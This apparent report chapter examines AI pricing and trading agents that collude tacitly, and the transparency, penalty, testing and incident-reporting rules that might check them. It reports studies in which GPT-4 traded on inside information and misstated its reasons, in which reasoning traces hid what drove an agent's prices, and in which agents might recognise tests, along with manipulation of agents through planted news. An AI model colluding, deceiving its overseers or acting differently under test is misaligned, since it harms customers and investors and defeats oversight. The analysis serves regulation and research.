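Keppo and colleagues tested how prices change when two sellers use different agents. When one seller cared only about the current round, the price fell from 1.80 to 1.62. When one couldn't see its rival's past prices, it fell to 1.58. A language model paired with a Q-learning program ended between 1.51 and 1.58, depending on whether the program was still learning. The first two results fit the condition for tacit collusion, which fails if either seller is impatient or too likely to go unpunished for cutting its price. But a large model paired with a smaller one from the same family charged almost as much as two large ones, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. A market with different models is therefore not necessarily competitive.

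How a firm connects the model to its shop matters at least as much. In Bichler and colleagues' market for identical products, agents that set a price every round and saw the full record of both sellers' prices kept prices well above cost. Agents that revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds, working from a summary, ended up close to cost. In separate runs that changed one feature at a time, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history reduced prices most. Firms make such choices mainly to save money on computing, and an inspector who reads only a firm's instructions to the model would miss them.

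The agents that revised their prices less often also earned 71% to 72% of all profits over 2,000 rounds when competing with four of the older learning algorithms. They did this by undercutting, which is good for customers. But their large share of profits gives sellers a reason to switch to language models, and some of those models will then compete with each other.

Small changes in the wording of instructions had effects their writers would hardly have predicted. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that earlier profit was worth more than later profit, which should make collusion harder, but prices stayed at about 1.69 and the agents wrote about price wars more often. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a small DeepSeek-based model that was told to avoid collusion raised its average price from 1.67 to 1.90. Customers paid more but profits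 fell, so this looks more like confusion than collusion. GPT-5.4 followed such instructions better.

### Trading

Learning algorithms can also soften competition in securities markets. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2024), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a few traders who each know something about an asset's true value. A large order moves the price toward that value and leaves less profit for everyone else with the same information. Traders who compete ignore this effect on others, so together they lose much of the profit they could have made. Traders run by Q-learning earned more than they would have if each had done its best against the others, because they all traded cautiously. As a result, market prices reflected less of what they knew.

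In some of these markets, the algorithms traded cautiously because the others would trade aggressively for a while if the price moved as though someone had traded too much. In others, particularly where random trading by outsiders was heavy, there was no such threat. An algorithm that lost money on a large order through bad luck stopped placing large orders, so it never learned that the loss was a fluke. After a lucky gain, it would place another large order and soon correct its estimate of how profitable they were. Because every algorithm learned in this lopsided way, they all became too cautious. A regulator looking for a scheme in such a market would find none, although the caution would still cost other investors money.

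Language models have broken rules more directly. In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio for a struggling firm. A colleague passed on a secret about a coming merger. The model had been told that management disapproved of trading on such information, but it often bought the shares anyway, though less often when the researchers reduced the pressure to perform. In similar simulations, models have also misstated their reasons when reporting the trade. Because the researchers built the scenario to make misconduct tempting, it shows that a model can behave this way, but not how often it would in actual use.

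Trading agents are also a new target for manipulation. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes a test in which a program wrote fake financial news and refined it based on the agents' reactions. Of the fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision and about 27% changed the trade. Someone who can move prices by planting a story that only software takes seriously risks much less money than a spoofer, whose decoy orders might be filled.

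### From simulations to real markets

Most of the pricing results come from one stylised market, which Calvano and colleagues popularised, so the agreement between research groups is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests. Language models may also have been trained on some of the many economics papers about collusion in this setting, and Fish and colleagues suggest that such texts could encourage collusive pricing. The market has no new entrants, and costs never change. Prices stayed high when Fish and colleagues added random changes in demand and gave one seller a better product, but nobody has tested all these complications together.

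*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* points out that many real markets have a stable set of competitors and predictable seasons, which make it easier for AI agents to coordinate. Real firms can also communicate, and Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models communicated and colluded.

Researchers often test trading agents in simulations that use past prices, which the model may remember from its training. According to Ren and colleagues, one study found that the agents' returns relative to risk fell by 51% to 62% when the test moved past the period covered by the training data. Good results on old data are therefore weak evidence of how many such agents could survive in a real market, or how much they could affect prices there.

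Direct evidence on live markets is scarce because the use of language models for pricing is recent and firms keep the details private. *Institutional AI* notes that simple repricing programs have been common among Amazon sellers for years. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have adopted generative AI for pricing. They also cite research showing that AI jobs have grown more than tenfold as a share of all pricing jobs since 2010, and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Markups may have grown faster because AI helps a firm judge what each customer will pay, which requires no coordination with rivals. Vendors' software often leaves the last step to a person, as in the designs Bichler and colleagues describe, where an agent prepares a price change and an employee approves it.

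In finance, the use of AI is spreading faster than its autonomy. Nearly half of the firms in one survey use generative AI in daily operations, according to *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026). Large American banks are using AI agents in trading, treasury and wealth management, according to *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026). But Alexander and Xiao (2026) warn in *An agentic bank?* that banks have no clear definition of adoption, so their claims about it deserve some scepticism.

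St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders interviewed in November 2026 thought fully autonomous trading was still a long way off, because an agent might go rogue and clients value human relationships. These traders know the work well, but they were being asked about their own jobs. Some agents already trade with real money in public competitions, and a private investor can connect one to a brokerage account without a risk department's approval. Large-scale autonomous trading may therefore appear first outside the firms that regulators watch most closely.

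### Whose intention?

Like spoofing, cartel and insider-trading offences depend on what somebody meant or knew. A cartel requires an agreement, and an insider-trading case normally requires someone who knew that the information was confidential. An operator who asked only for profit may have made no agreement and may not have known that any information was confidential. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who asks a chatbot whether using it to set prices would lead to collusion with other sellers. When they put this question to GPT-4, it answered no, although agents based on GPT-4 had charged collusive prices. Several merchants could therefore act in good faith and still overcharge their customers.

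The failed prosecution of the programmer Jitesh Thakkar suggests that the developer would be hard to convict too. The model isn't a legal person, so a court can't punish it, but its purpose could still matter as evidence against the firm that used it. The obvious evidence of that purpose is the text the model wrote before acting, though this can be an unreliable account of why it acted. Whether the text can reveal collusion is a question for monitoring.

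Experiments are a better way to establish something like intent. Fish and colleagues could return to a particular round, change one thing and see whether the price changed, which nobody can do with a human manager. An investigator could similarly remove the inside tip from an agent's records and rerun the decision many times. If the agent buys the shares in 80% of runs with the tip and 5% without it, the tip was almost certainly the reason. This shows what caused the trade, which is most of what a court wants to know, but not whether the agent understood the trade was wrong. The test also requires the same model and the same inputs. Ren and colleagues note that vendors update their models without the user's involvement and that agents don't reliably repeat a decision even on identical inputs. The firm would therefore have to keep the old version, and the investigator would have to compare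 many runs rather than rely on a single replay.

Others would rather not consider intent. Keppo and colleagues point out that high prices harm customers whatever reasoning produced them, and that nobody can read an executive's mind either. One objection is that this would hold software to a stricter standard than people, who may lawfully watch a rival's price and match it. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* responds that the law tolerates tacit collusion among people because it is rare and hard to prove, and that this reason disappears if software does it reliably. That is a good argument for changing the law if collusion turns out to be as easy in real markets as in simulated ones. But a court would still need a way to decide which high prices to punish, since prices can be high without collusion in a market with few sellers and high costs of entry.

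Officials have so far concentrated on holding firms responsible for their software. Daniel Glad, a senior official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." According to Ren and colleagues, the European Securities and Markets Authority holds trading firms fully responsible for algorithms they buy from others. New American guidance on how banks should manage model risk, however, does not cover AI agents. Holding firms responsible works where the conduct itself is unlawful, as misleading orders are in Europe. It does not address tacit collusion, because a manager who set the same prices for the same reasons would generally not have broken the law.

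## Would transparency rules stop AI agents from colluding or manipulating markets?

An AI agent has no money of its own and can't go to prison, so the most direct way to penalise it for collusion is through its operator, the person or firm it acts for, who chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides what data it receives. Suppose two online shops let agents set their prices, the agents keep prices high, and each operator earns an extra 10,000 a month. If the authorities have a 2% chance of detecting this in any month, they need 50 months on average to catch a colluder, who has earned 500,000 by then. Collusion therefore stops being profitable only when detection costs the operator more than 500,000, and a small shop may not have that much to lose. If better records raised the monthly chance to 10%, a loss of just over 100,000 would be enough.

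The calculation also assumes that the operator knows what the agent is doing, but a merchant who asked the agent only for profit may not know. If the law punished only deliberate collusion, that merchant would have no reason to find out. Holding operators responsible for results would give them a reason, but merchants and courts would then need a way to recognise a collusive price.

### Penalties that reach the agent

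A penalty can also change an agent's behavior directly, if the agent's instructions mention it or if the profit figures the agent receives already have it deducted. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested both methods in the simulated market from the pricing experiments, where two competing sellers would charge 1.47 and a single owner of both products would charge 1.92. The agents ran on the language model DeepSeek-V3.1. In half of the runs, their instructions stressed profit. In the other half, the instructions also mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales.

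In some runs, the instructions warned that the market was being monitored. In others, a formula deducted an expected penalty from each agent's profit, and the deduction grew with how much and how long the agent overcharged. Garra did not tell the agents about the formula, so it could affect them only through lower profits. A third group of runs added a seller that picked random prices around 1.47, which lowers the competitive price to 1.38.

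| Measure | Competitive price | Average price, instructions stressing profit | Average price, instructions mentioning that low prices sell more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.47 | 1.73 | 1.40 |
| Warning about monitoring | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| Deduction that grows with overcharging | 1.47 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Extra seller with random prices | 1.38 | 1.33 | 1.29 |

The deduction worked better than the warning, although it took less than 5% of the agents' profit in the last 50 rounds. Each average price comes from only seven runs, so small differences mean little. The formula draws on Joseph Harrington's 2005 model of cartels, in which a fixed fine doesn't change the price that a cartel finally settles on. If the fine is the same at every price, the cartel may as well charge the most profitable one. Damages that rise with the overcharge make each further increase less attractive. The extra seller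 lowered prices most, but partly by adding ordinary competition.

A similar test in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* was less successful. A second language model acted as a warden and fined the sellers as it saw fit. The average price fell only from 1.67 to 1.64, and the fines came to a few percent of profit, much as in Garra's experiment. A fixed formula may be easier to learn from than a warden's varying judgment, but this is a guess because the two tests also used different models. Warnings also did little in this market. The average price was 1.62 when the instructions mentioned monitoring of behavior, 1.72 when they mentioned monitoring of the agent's thoughts, and 1.57 when they mentioned both, with overlapping margins of error.

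The authorities or a marketplace could also punish the agent by restricting it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the options: a marketplace could lower the agent's trust score, take away its memory or tools, confine it to low-value deals, suspend it or ban it. But copying software costs almost nothing. If a marketplace bans "Model A", the developer can change 1% of its parameters and bring it back as "Model A.1". A ban is therefore an effective punishment only if it applies to the operator's account, whatever software the operator uses next.

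Suspension can hurt customers too. If the marketplace suspends one of two sellers, the other has no competitor left. In the simulated market, a lone seller would charge about 1.80, which is much closer to the monopoly price than to 1.47.

### Registering agents

Authorities can penalise only the operators they can identify. Technical standards already let agents identify themselves to each other and prove that they may use an account. However, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), these standards do not establish who is legally responsible for what an agent does. A shop may rent its pricing agent from a software company, which builds it on another company's model and feeds it prices bought from a data seller. A log can prove that the agent had permission to change the shop's prices, but not which of the four businesses should pay for an overcharge.

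Blycha and colleagues propose a register that ties each agent to at least one identified person or company. Each time the agent acts, a computer would check the legal terms attached to it, and the responsible person could withdraw its authority. Investigators would not have to search for an agent's owner if the entries were true. However, the American register of company owners had few users, and hardly anyone checked what companies filed. An operator could also register an agent under a company with almost no assets, so a court could collect almost nothing in fines. Requiring a deposit or insurance policy would address this better than requiring more disclosure.

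For registration to work, someone must also be able to turn unregistered agents away. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe how this power shrinks as agents operate outside their own organisation. A company that runs all the agents in a system can stop any of them. A marketplace can set conditions for many companies' agents and expel those that break them. On the open internet, nobody has authority over everyone. Registration therefore suits stock exchanges and online marketplaces best, and would do least where two websites read each other's prices.

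A register alone doesn't lower prices. It would be more useful if each entry also listed the underlying model, as a label on securities orders could.

### Logs and reasoning traces

Once investigators have found the operator, they need to know what the agent did and why. Ren and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show what this requires. On Monday, someone plants a false headline saying that analysts have upgraded a company. The agent stores the belief that the company's prospects are good, buys 2,000 shares two days later and 1,000 more two days after that, and then loses money. The agent would explain that the upgrade made the shares attractive, which would not help investigators discover that the headline was false.

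A reviewer would need the headline with its source and arrival time, the agent's memory, the model and instruction versions, the messages between agents, the reason attached to each order, and any human approval. The reviewer would also need a record that the agent can't alter, such as the broker's statement, which in the invented case shows 2,800 shares where the agent counts 3,000. Records like these can distinguish an agent deceived by a manipulator from one that is itself manipulating the market. None of the studies that Ren and colleagues reviewed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

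Even good records don't always show which agent was at fault. In a benchmark of tasks that groups of agents had failed, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive mistake in only 14.2%. That may be accurate enough to decide which operator to question, but it is a poor basis for an automatic fine.

The record that looks most useful to a regulator is the reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. If an agent wrote that it would keep its price high to avoid a price war, a regulator could use this to open a case. Lee and Park tested how well this would work with nine models. For the two-seller market, they compared the causes each agent's traces gave for its prices, such as the rival's last price, with the causes a statistical analysis found in the actual prices. GPT-5's stated reasons matched its behavior best,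 scoring 0.94 out of 1, yet it kept prices above the competitive level with both two and three sellers.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most collusive model, earned close to the full monopoly profit when there were two sellers. Its reasoning traces were less accurate about what caused its prices, but they expressed cooperative intentions, and its prices followed those intentions. An investigator reading the traces would learn that the agent meant to keep prices high, which is lawful without an agreement. Across the nine models, honest reasoning was not associated with low prices, though a sample this small could have shown only a strong link.

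A trace can also fail to show why the agent acted. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* changed a small DeepSeek-based model's behavior by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal state while it wrote. One setting lowered the average price to 1.49, close to the competitive level, while the opposite setting gave the sellers 78% of the extra profit a monopolist would make. A language model that read the traces estimated the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% in every case, and a panel of seven models did no better at telling the settings apart. The intervention was artificial, however, and an unaltered model's text may reveal more. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's written plan, its prices changed.

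Searching traces for suspicious words would also produce false alarms. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found that GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and matched a rival's price cuts. Several open models wrote about price wars in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated.

If traces were used as evidence, operators would have a reason to choose models that write little, or to delete the traces early. A duty to keep logs would be less vulnerable to this if it also covered instructions, inputs and prices, which the operator needs anyway. Instructions matter most in manipulation cases, where they could reveal the operator's intent, as Sarao's emails revealed his.

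Some evidence may come from insiders. In the European truck cartel, the manufacturer MAN reported the others and escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the rest paid €2.93 billion in total. Idowu and colleagues propose similar immunity for the first AI agent to report a collusive pattern. This could break up an explicit deal between agents. But sellers whose agents raised prices without any agreement have broken no law, so immunity gives them no reason to report.

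### Screening prices

A marketplace or an authority can examine an agent's prices without establishing what the agent was thinking. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a statistical test for this. A competing seller charges the price that earns it the most under the market conditions, so the test looks for profit that a seller repeatedly passed up. In the simulated market, two sellers who both charge 1.92 each pass up about 7 a round, the amount either could gain by undercutting the other. When both charge 1.47, they pass up nothing. An algorithm that keeps passing up profit fails the test, even if nobody can prove an agreement between the sellers.

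The auditor needs to know what other prices would have earned, so the original test worked only for algorithms that occasionally tried every price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) relaxes that requirement, but shows that an algorithm can pass by imitating one with higher costs. The sellers in the simulated market have a cost of 1. If each claimed a cost of about 1.53, a price of 1.92 would look competitive.

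Tax offices often face this problem. When Ecuador's tax authority confronted companies with their real revenue, they declared higher costs along with it. Price screening would therefore need third-party reports, such as invoices from the sellers' suppliers, which are easier to collect for paint than for software or advice.

A marketplace could run such tests cheaply because it already holds every price and sale. But it usually earns a commission on each sale, so it may be reluctant to accuse its largest sellers. Banks that monitor their own customers face the same conflict. An authority has less to gain from staying silent, but it would have to require others to hand over the data.

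Prices also can't show whether anyone is enforcing them. Tran and Yu trained copies of a small language model in a pricing game, some against an opponent that always copied the agent's last price and others against one that often undercut it. After training, they paired each agent with a copy of itself. Pairs from both groups charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so their records looked the same.

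The researchers then copied a running market and forced one agent to cut its price by 10% for a single round. They compared the other agent's next price with its price in the untouched copy. Agents trained against the price-copier ignored the cut, so it was profitable. Those trained against the undercutter matched it in full, so it lost money, but this pattern appeared in only four of nine training runs. Customers pay the same either way, but the remedy differs. The first seller to try a lower price may end the problem if nobody retaliates, but somebody has to stop agents that punish every cut.

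The same method casts doubt on some earlier findings of collusion. Among the language models that Tran and Yu prompted but did not train, only Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.2 responded to a price cut more strongly than ordinary competition would explain. Qwen3-32B responded the same way when only the current round's profit counted, so it was not protecting future profits. GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, but it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Most of the other models were pricing badly. Multiplying all amounts of money by ten should not change prices relative to cost, but it did in six of seven set-ups. In a simulated securities market, no untrained model punished a rival for trading aggressively unless instructed to. Both markets are simple, and many frontier models remain untested.

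A regulator can't copy a live market. Tran and Yu suggest testing agents in a replica or comparing similar markets in which one seller cuts its price. An authority could arrange such a price cut by asking a willing seller to hold a week-long sale.

### Public rules with automatic penalties

The 2026 experiment in *Institutional AI* combined monitoring with penalties that the agents knew about in advance. In each run, two language models acted as firms that chose how much of two products to make. Each firm had a limit on its total output, and prices fell as output rose. The firms could raise profits by dividing the market, with each making mostly a different product.

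The researchers compared three arrangements. Some firms had no rules. Others were told not to collude, divide the market or restrict output, but faced no consequences if they did. The rest faced public rules enforced by a program. After every round, the program used fixed thresholds, with no language model, to check whether the firms had changed output together, had stopped varying it, or had become too specialised or dominant.

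A first violation led to a warning. Later violations brought fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and then suspension for several rounds. A firm could earn credits toward a lower fine after two rounds of better behavior. Each firm's instructions included its current status and its rival's, and the program recorded every action in a log that nobody could alter.

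The researchers paired three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with themselves and with each other. They ran each arrangement 90 times and scored each run from 0, for no sign of a divided market, to 4, for a severely divided one.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Public rules with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scoring 3 or 4 | 71% | 69% | 24% |
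| Runs scoring 4 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Firms' total profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written prohibition made hardly any difference, and GPT-5 Mini paired with itself divided the market more with the prohibition than without it (3.60 against 2.93). The enforced rules lowered the score in all six pairings. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions, because suspending a firm required a longer run of violations.

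These fines were far larger than the ones in the warden test, which may be why they worked. The researchers start from the same condition as Becker's model, and a firm that loses its whole profit each round gains nothing by continuing. Not every agent responded, though. One GPT-5 Mini firm had paid $3,028 in penalties by round 25 and was still paying the top rate.

The result is weaker than the table suggests. The program penalised specialisation and concentration, which are also what the score measures, so a firm could improve its score by spreading its output without competing harder. The notices also advised firms to diversify, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that advice from the effect of the fines. Profits fell by 16%, but the fines account for part of that, and the researchers did not report how much customers saved.

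Fixed thresholds would also be harder to set in a real market. If the price of flour doubled, every bakery in a town would raise its prices in the same week, and a program looking for simultaneous price changes would flag all of them. An authority could let the program issue warnings and leave fines to a person who can find out why prices rose. This would be slower, but it would prevent some wrongful fines, which weaken deterrence.

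### When publishing prices helps sellers

Transparency can make collusion easier. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual makers of ready-mixed concrete actually charged, after discounts, hoping to encourage competition. Within a year, prices had risen by 15% to 20%. A 1997 study by Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard found that neither higher demand nor a shortage of capacity explained the increase. Once prices were published, a firm could no longer win a customer with a secret discount, because its rivals would find out.

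Chile had a similar experience with petrol. From 2012, stations had to report their prices to a public website, and Fernando Luco estimated that their margins rose by about a tenth on average. Margins rose less where drivers looked up prices more often. In Israel, where supermarkets had to put all their prices online in 2015, Itai Ater and Oren Rigbi found that prices fell by 4% to 5%, helped by price comparisons in the media. Publishing prices therefore helps whichever side uses them more, sellers or customers. AI agents make publication worse for customers, because an agent can read every rival's price every minute and most shoppers won't.

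The pricing experiments support the same conclusion, since prices fell when agents could not see what their rivals charged. Idowu and colleagues describe the European Commission using similar reasoning in 2016, when it made container shipping companies stop announcing future price increases that they were free to withdraw, because the announcements let them signal to each other.

A confidential report to an authority avoids this danger, since the authority can test the data without showing it to competitors. The authority could still publish averages, or figures too old to help anyone retaliate. Competitors can already see prices on a website, because customers need them and software can read them. A report adds most where buyers negotiate in private, as they do for concrete, freight and many business supplies.

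The same caution applies to publishing agents' instructions and algorithms. If operators had to publish how their agents respond to a price cut, every rival would know in advance that cutting prices was pointless. An authority that wants this information should request it privately.

### Testing agents before use

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes to rely less on watching agents and more on testing them before they are allowed to set prices. Testers would measure an agent's prices and profits and ignore its explanations. The agent would have to charge close to the competitive price. Pricing too low would also fail, because an agent that loses money through confusion isn't competing well. It would face many opponents, including copies of itself and some known to collude. The tests would stay secret and change often so that developers couldn't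 train for them. Each certificate would cover one set of instructions, and retraining the agent or changing its instructions would cancel it.

One objection to the proposal is that courts can already infer collusion from market evidence. The researchers reply that prices are high in many markets for innocent reasons, such as a small number of sellers, so courts would either punish lawful conduct or do nothing. A second objection is that competition between AI vendors will solve the problem, but the researchers argue that shops will prefer the agent that earns them the most. A third is that regulators should let firms use agents and punish violations later. The researchers reply that collusive agents leave no evidence to act on.

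The last reply goes too far. Reasoning traces may be poor evidence, but Tran and Yu's forced price cuts revealed differences that neither text nor prices had shown. Their results also make certification look harder. When they added a reference price to the instructions, 12 of 19 trained agents adopted it. An agent that passed with one set of instructions could therefore fail with another that differs by a single number, so a broad certificate would mean little. A certificate covering a single set of instructions would be expensive for a small shop, but a vendor could pay for it instead and sell the agent with its instructions locked. Similarly, Indian brokers now need approval for the trading algorithms they offer.

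Agents might also recognise the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions when their software detected an official test, and a model could similarly price competitively in a simulation and differently in a real shop. The researchers suggest examining the model's internal state for signs that it has recognised a test, since its written reasoning may not mention this. Such checks are still experimental. Testers also know the competitive price only because they designed the simulated market. For a real product they would have to estimate it from costs and demand, which brings back the problem of invented costs.

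### What pricing-algorithm laws require

Recent American laws and cases approach pricing software in three ways, none of them designed for agents that collude on their own.

Since November 2025, a business in New York that uses a customer's personal data to set an individual price by algorithm must show the customer the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 for each violation. A shop whose agent follows its rivals' prices and charges everyone the same doesn't have to display anything. The notice reveals neither the pricing method nor other customers' prices, so it gives competitors little help, but it also gives authorities no information about collusion.

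California changed its competition law instead. AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing methods that two or more businesses use and that draw on competitors' data. It prohibits using or distributing such a method as part of a conspiracy, or coercing anyone into adopting the prices it recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that rule out independent decisions. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for companies from $1 million to $6 million. The two laws increase the expected penalty, but they require no regular reports, and plaintiffs must still prove conspiracy or coercion to win. The laws would probably not cover two shops whose separate agents learned to avoid a price war.

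Federal courts have been cautious about finding competitors liable for using the same pricing software. In August 2025 an appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas Strip hotels that had licensed the same software, holding that the licences did not in themselves restrain competition. The case did not involve hotels pooling confidential data through the software.

The Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, centered on pooled data. The department alleged in 2024 that landlords gave RealPage private information about their leases and that the software used it to recommend rents to their competitors. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed not to use competitors' private data when its software recommends a rent, and to train its models on such data only if it is at least a year old. It also agreed to change features that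 discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and to accept a court-appointed monitor.

The age limit follows the same logic as the Danish case, because a landlord can't punish a discount it learns about a year later. The monitor can inspect the software, which no customer could do. But the settlement binds only one company, and it addresses coordination through private data, which is the easiest kind to prove. An agent that reads only public prices doesn't need private data. None of these measures requires a business to tell an authority that an AI agent sets its prices, so an authority that wanted to screen those prices would first have to find out which businesses use such agents.

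## What does finance teach about reporting duties for companies that build AI?

Regulators may struggle to find every shop that lets an AI agent set its prices, but they can easily find the companies that train the most capable models, because there are few of them and they need enormous computing power. Three American states and the European Union now require these frontier developers to publish documents, report incidents and, in one state, hire auditors. Banks and listed companies have had similar duties for decades.

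### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework describing how they test for and limit catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. If these companies materially change their framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. About every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from models they use internally.

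Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

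New York and Illinois copied most of this. The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The governor signed it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly independent audit.

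Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which is voluntary but signed by most of the relevant companies, sets deadlines. A developer has two days to report that its model led to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

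| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who reads it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's financial regulator | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office, and national authorities where relevant |
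| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

All three states also require a developer to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The offices that receive these reports have very different powers. California's emergency office must review developers' reports and may pass them on to other parts of government, but the law gives it no power to inspect a model or stop its release. Only the Attorney General can sue for a fine. New York's office can write rules that require more information, and it charges developers for its running costs, so it probably won't depend on the state budget for staff. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate the model, order changes and have the model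 withdrawn. The European Commission (2026) describes these powers as a fallback if talks with developers fail.

### Reporting on oneself

A frontier developer that reports an incident is accusing itself, whereas a bank that files a suspicious transaction report is accusing someone else. Income that only the taxpayer reports, where the Danish audits found most of the evasion, is therefore a better guide to how honest the developer will be than wages reported by employers. Defensive filing is an unlikely problem here, and failure to report is a more likely one.

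The reporting triggers make it easier for AI developers to stay silent. A bank reports suspicious activity before anyone knows whether a crime took place. In the three states, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only once it has led to someone being hurt or to catastrophic damage. By then the thief may have had the model for a year. Only the clause on deceptive models covers a near miss, and it depends on the developer noticing that its model has deceived it. A developer that monitors its models less has less to report, and the state laws set no minimum standard of monitoring beyond what each developer promises in its own framework. Banks can be punished for poor monitoring, as Bank of America was in 2026.

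The EU AI Office's code goes further on both points. It counts the theft of model weights as a reportable breach whether or not anyone is hurt, and it commits developers to look for incidents in police reports, the press and social media. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes a first reported case of an AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation, in July 2026, days before the EU's enforcement powers began. The code's five-day deadline would apply to a serious breach of that kind, but the state laws would cover it only if it killed or injured someone, did catastrophic damage, or involved the model deceiving its developer.

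Customers also can't sue American banks over their reports, but AI developers have no such protection. The state AI laws excuse honest mistakes in developers' public statements, but give no immunity to a developer that reports an incident. In Illinois the report goes straight to the Attorney General, who can then sue the developer for breaking its own framework. The EU's position is that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether this will hold. States would lose little money by waiving fines for violations that developers promptly report themselves, since the fines are small. The waiver would have to exclude deliberate violations, or developers could break the rules on purpose and avoid the fine by reporting it.

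### Secrecy and feedback

Incident reports are exempt from public records requests in all three states. The case for secrecy is stronger here than it is for banks, because others could use a description of how someone got around a model's safeguards to do the same. But published accounts work because outsiders read them, and with this exemption, investors, customers and rival developers will learn about an incident only if the authority or the developer tells them.

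Banks complain that they hear little about what becomes of their reports. California, New York and Illinois will each publish a yearly summary of AI incidents with the names removed. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's is due in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. This format suits millions of bank reports better than a handful of AI incidents. If six developers report two incidents between them, any summary detailed enough to teach the others much will identify the company involved. A confidential briefing for all the developers would serve them better, and the laws neither forbid nor require one.

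The EU has the most useful form of feedback because its staff talk to developers regularly. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, the EU has also published a template for incident reports, which should make reports from different companies comparable.

### Auditors and employees

Under the first two state laws, outsiders mostly have to rely on a developer's own account of what it does. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move to independent verification. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid copying or note-taking and require the work to be done on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit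 report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Attorney General also has a right only to a redacted version.

The audit tests whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, but not whether the model is safe. A developer can be fined for breaking its framework, so a company that promises to stop training at a certain level of danger takes on a liability that a company with vague promises avoids. Accounting has a milder form of this problem, because managers choose some of their own estimates. But auditors judge a company's accounts against standards that the company did not write, and no such standards exist yet for AI safety.

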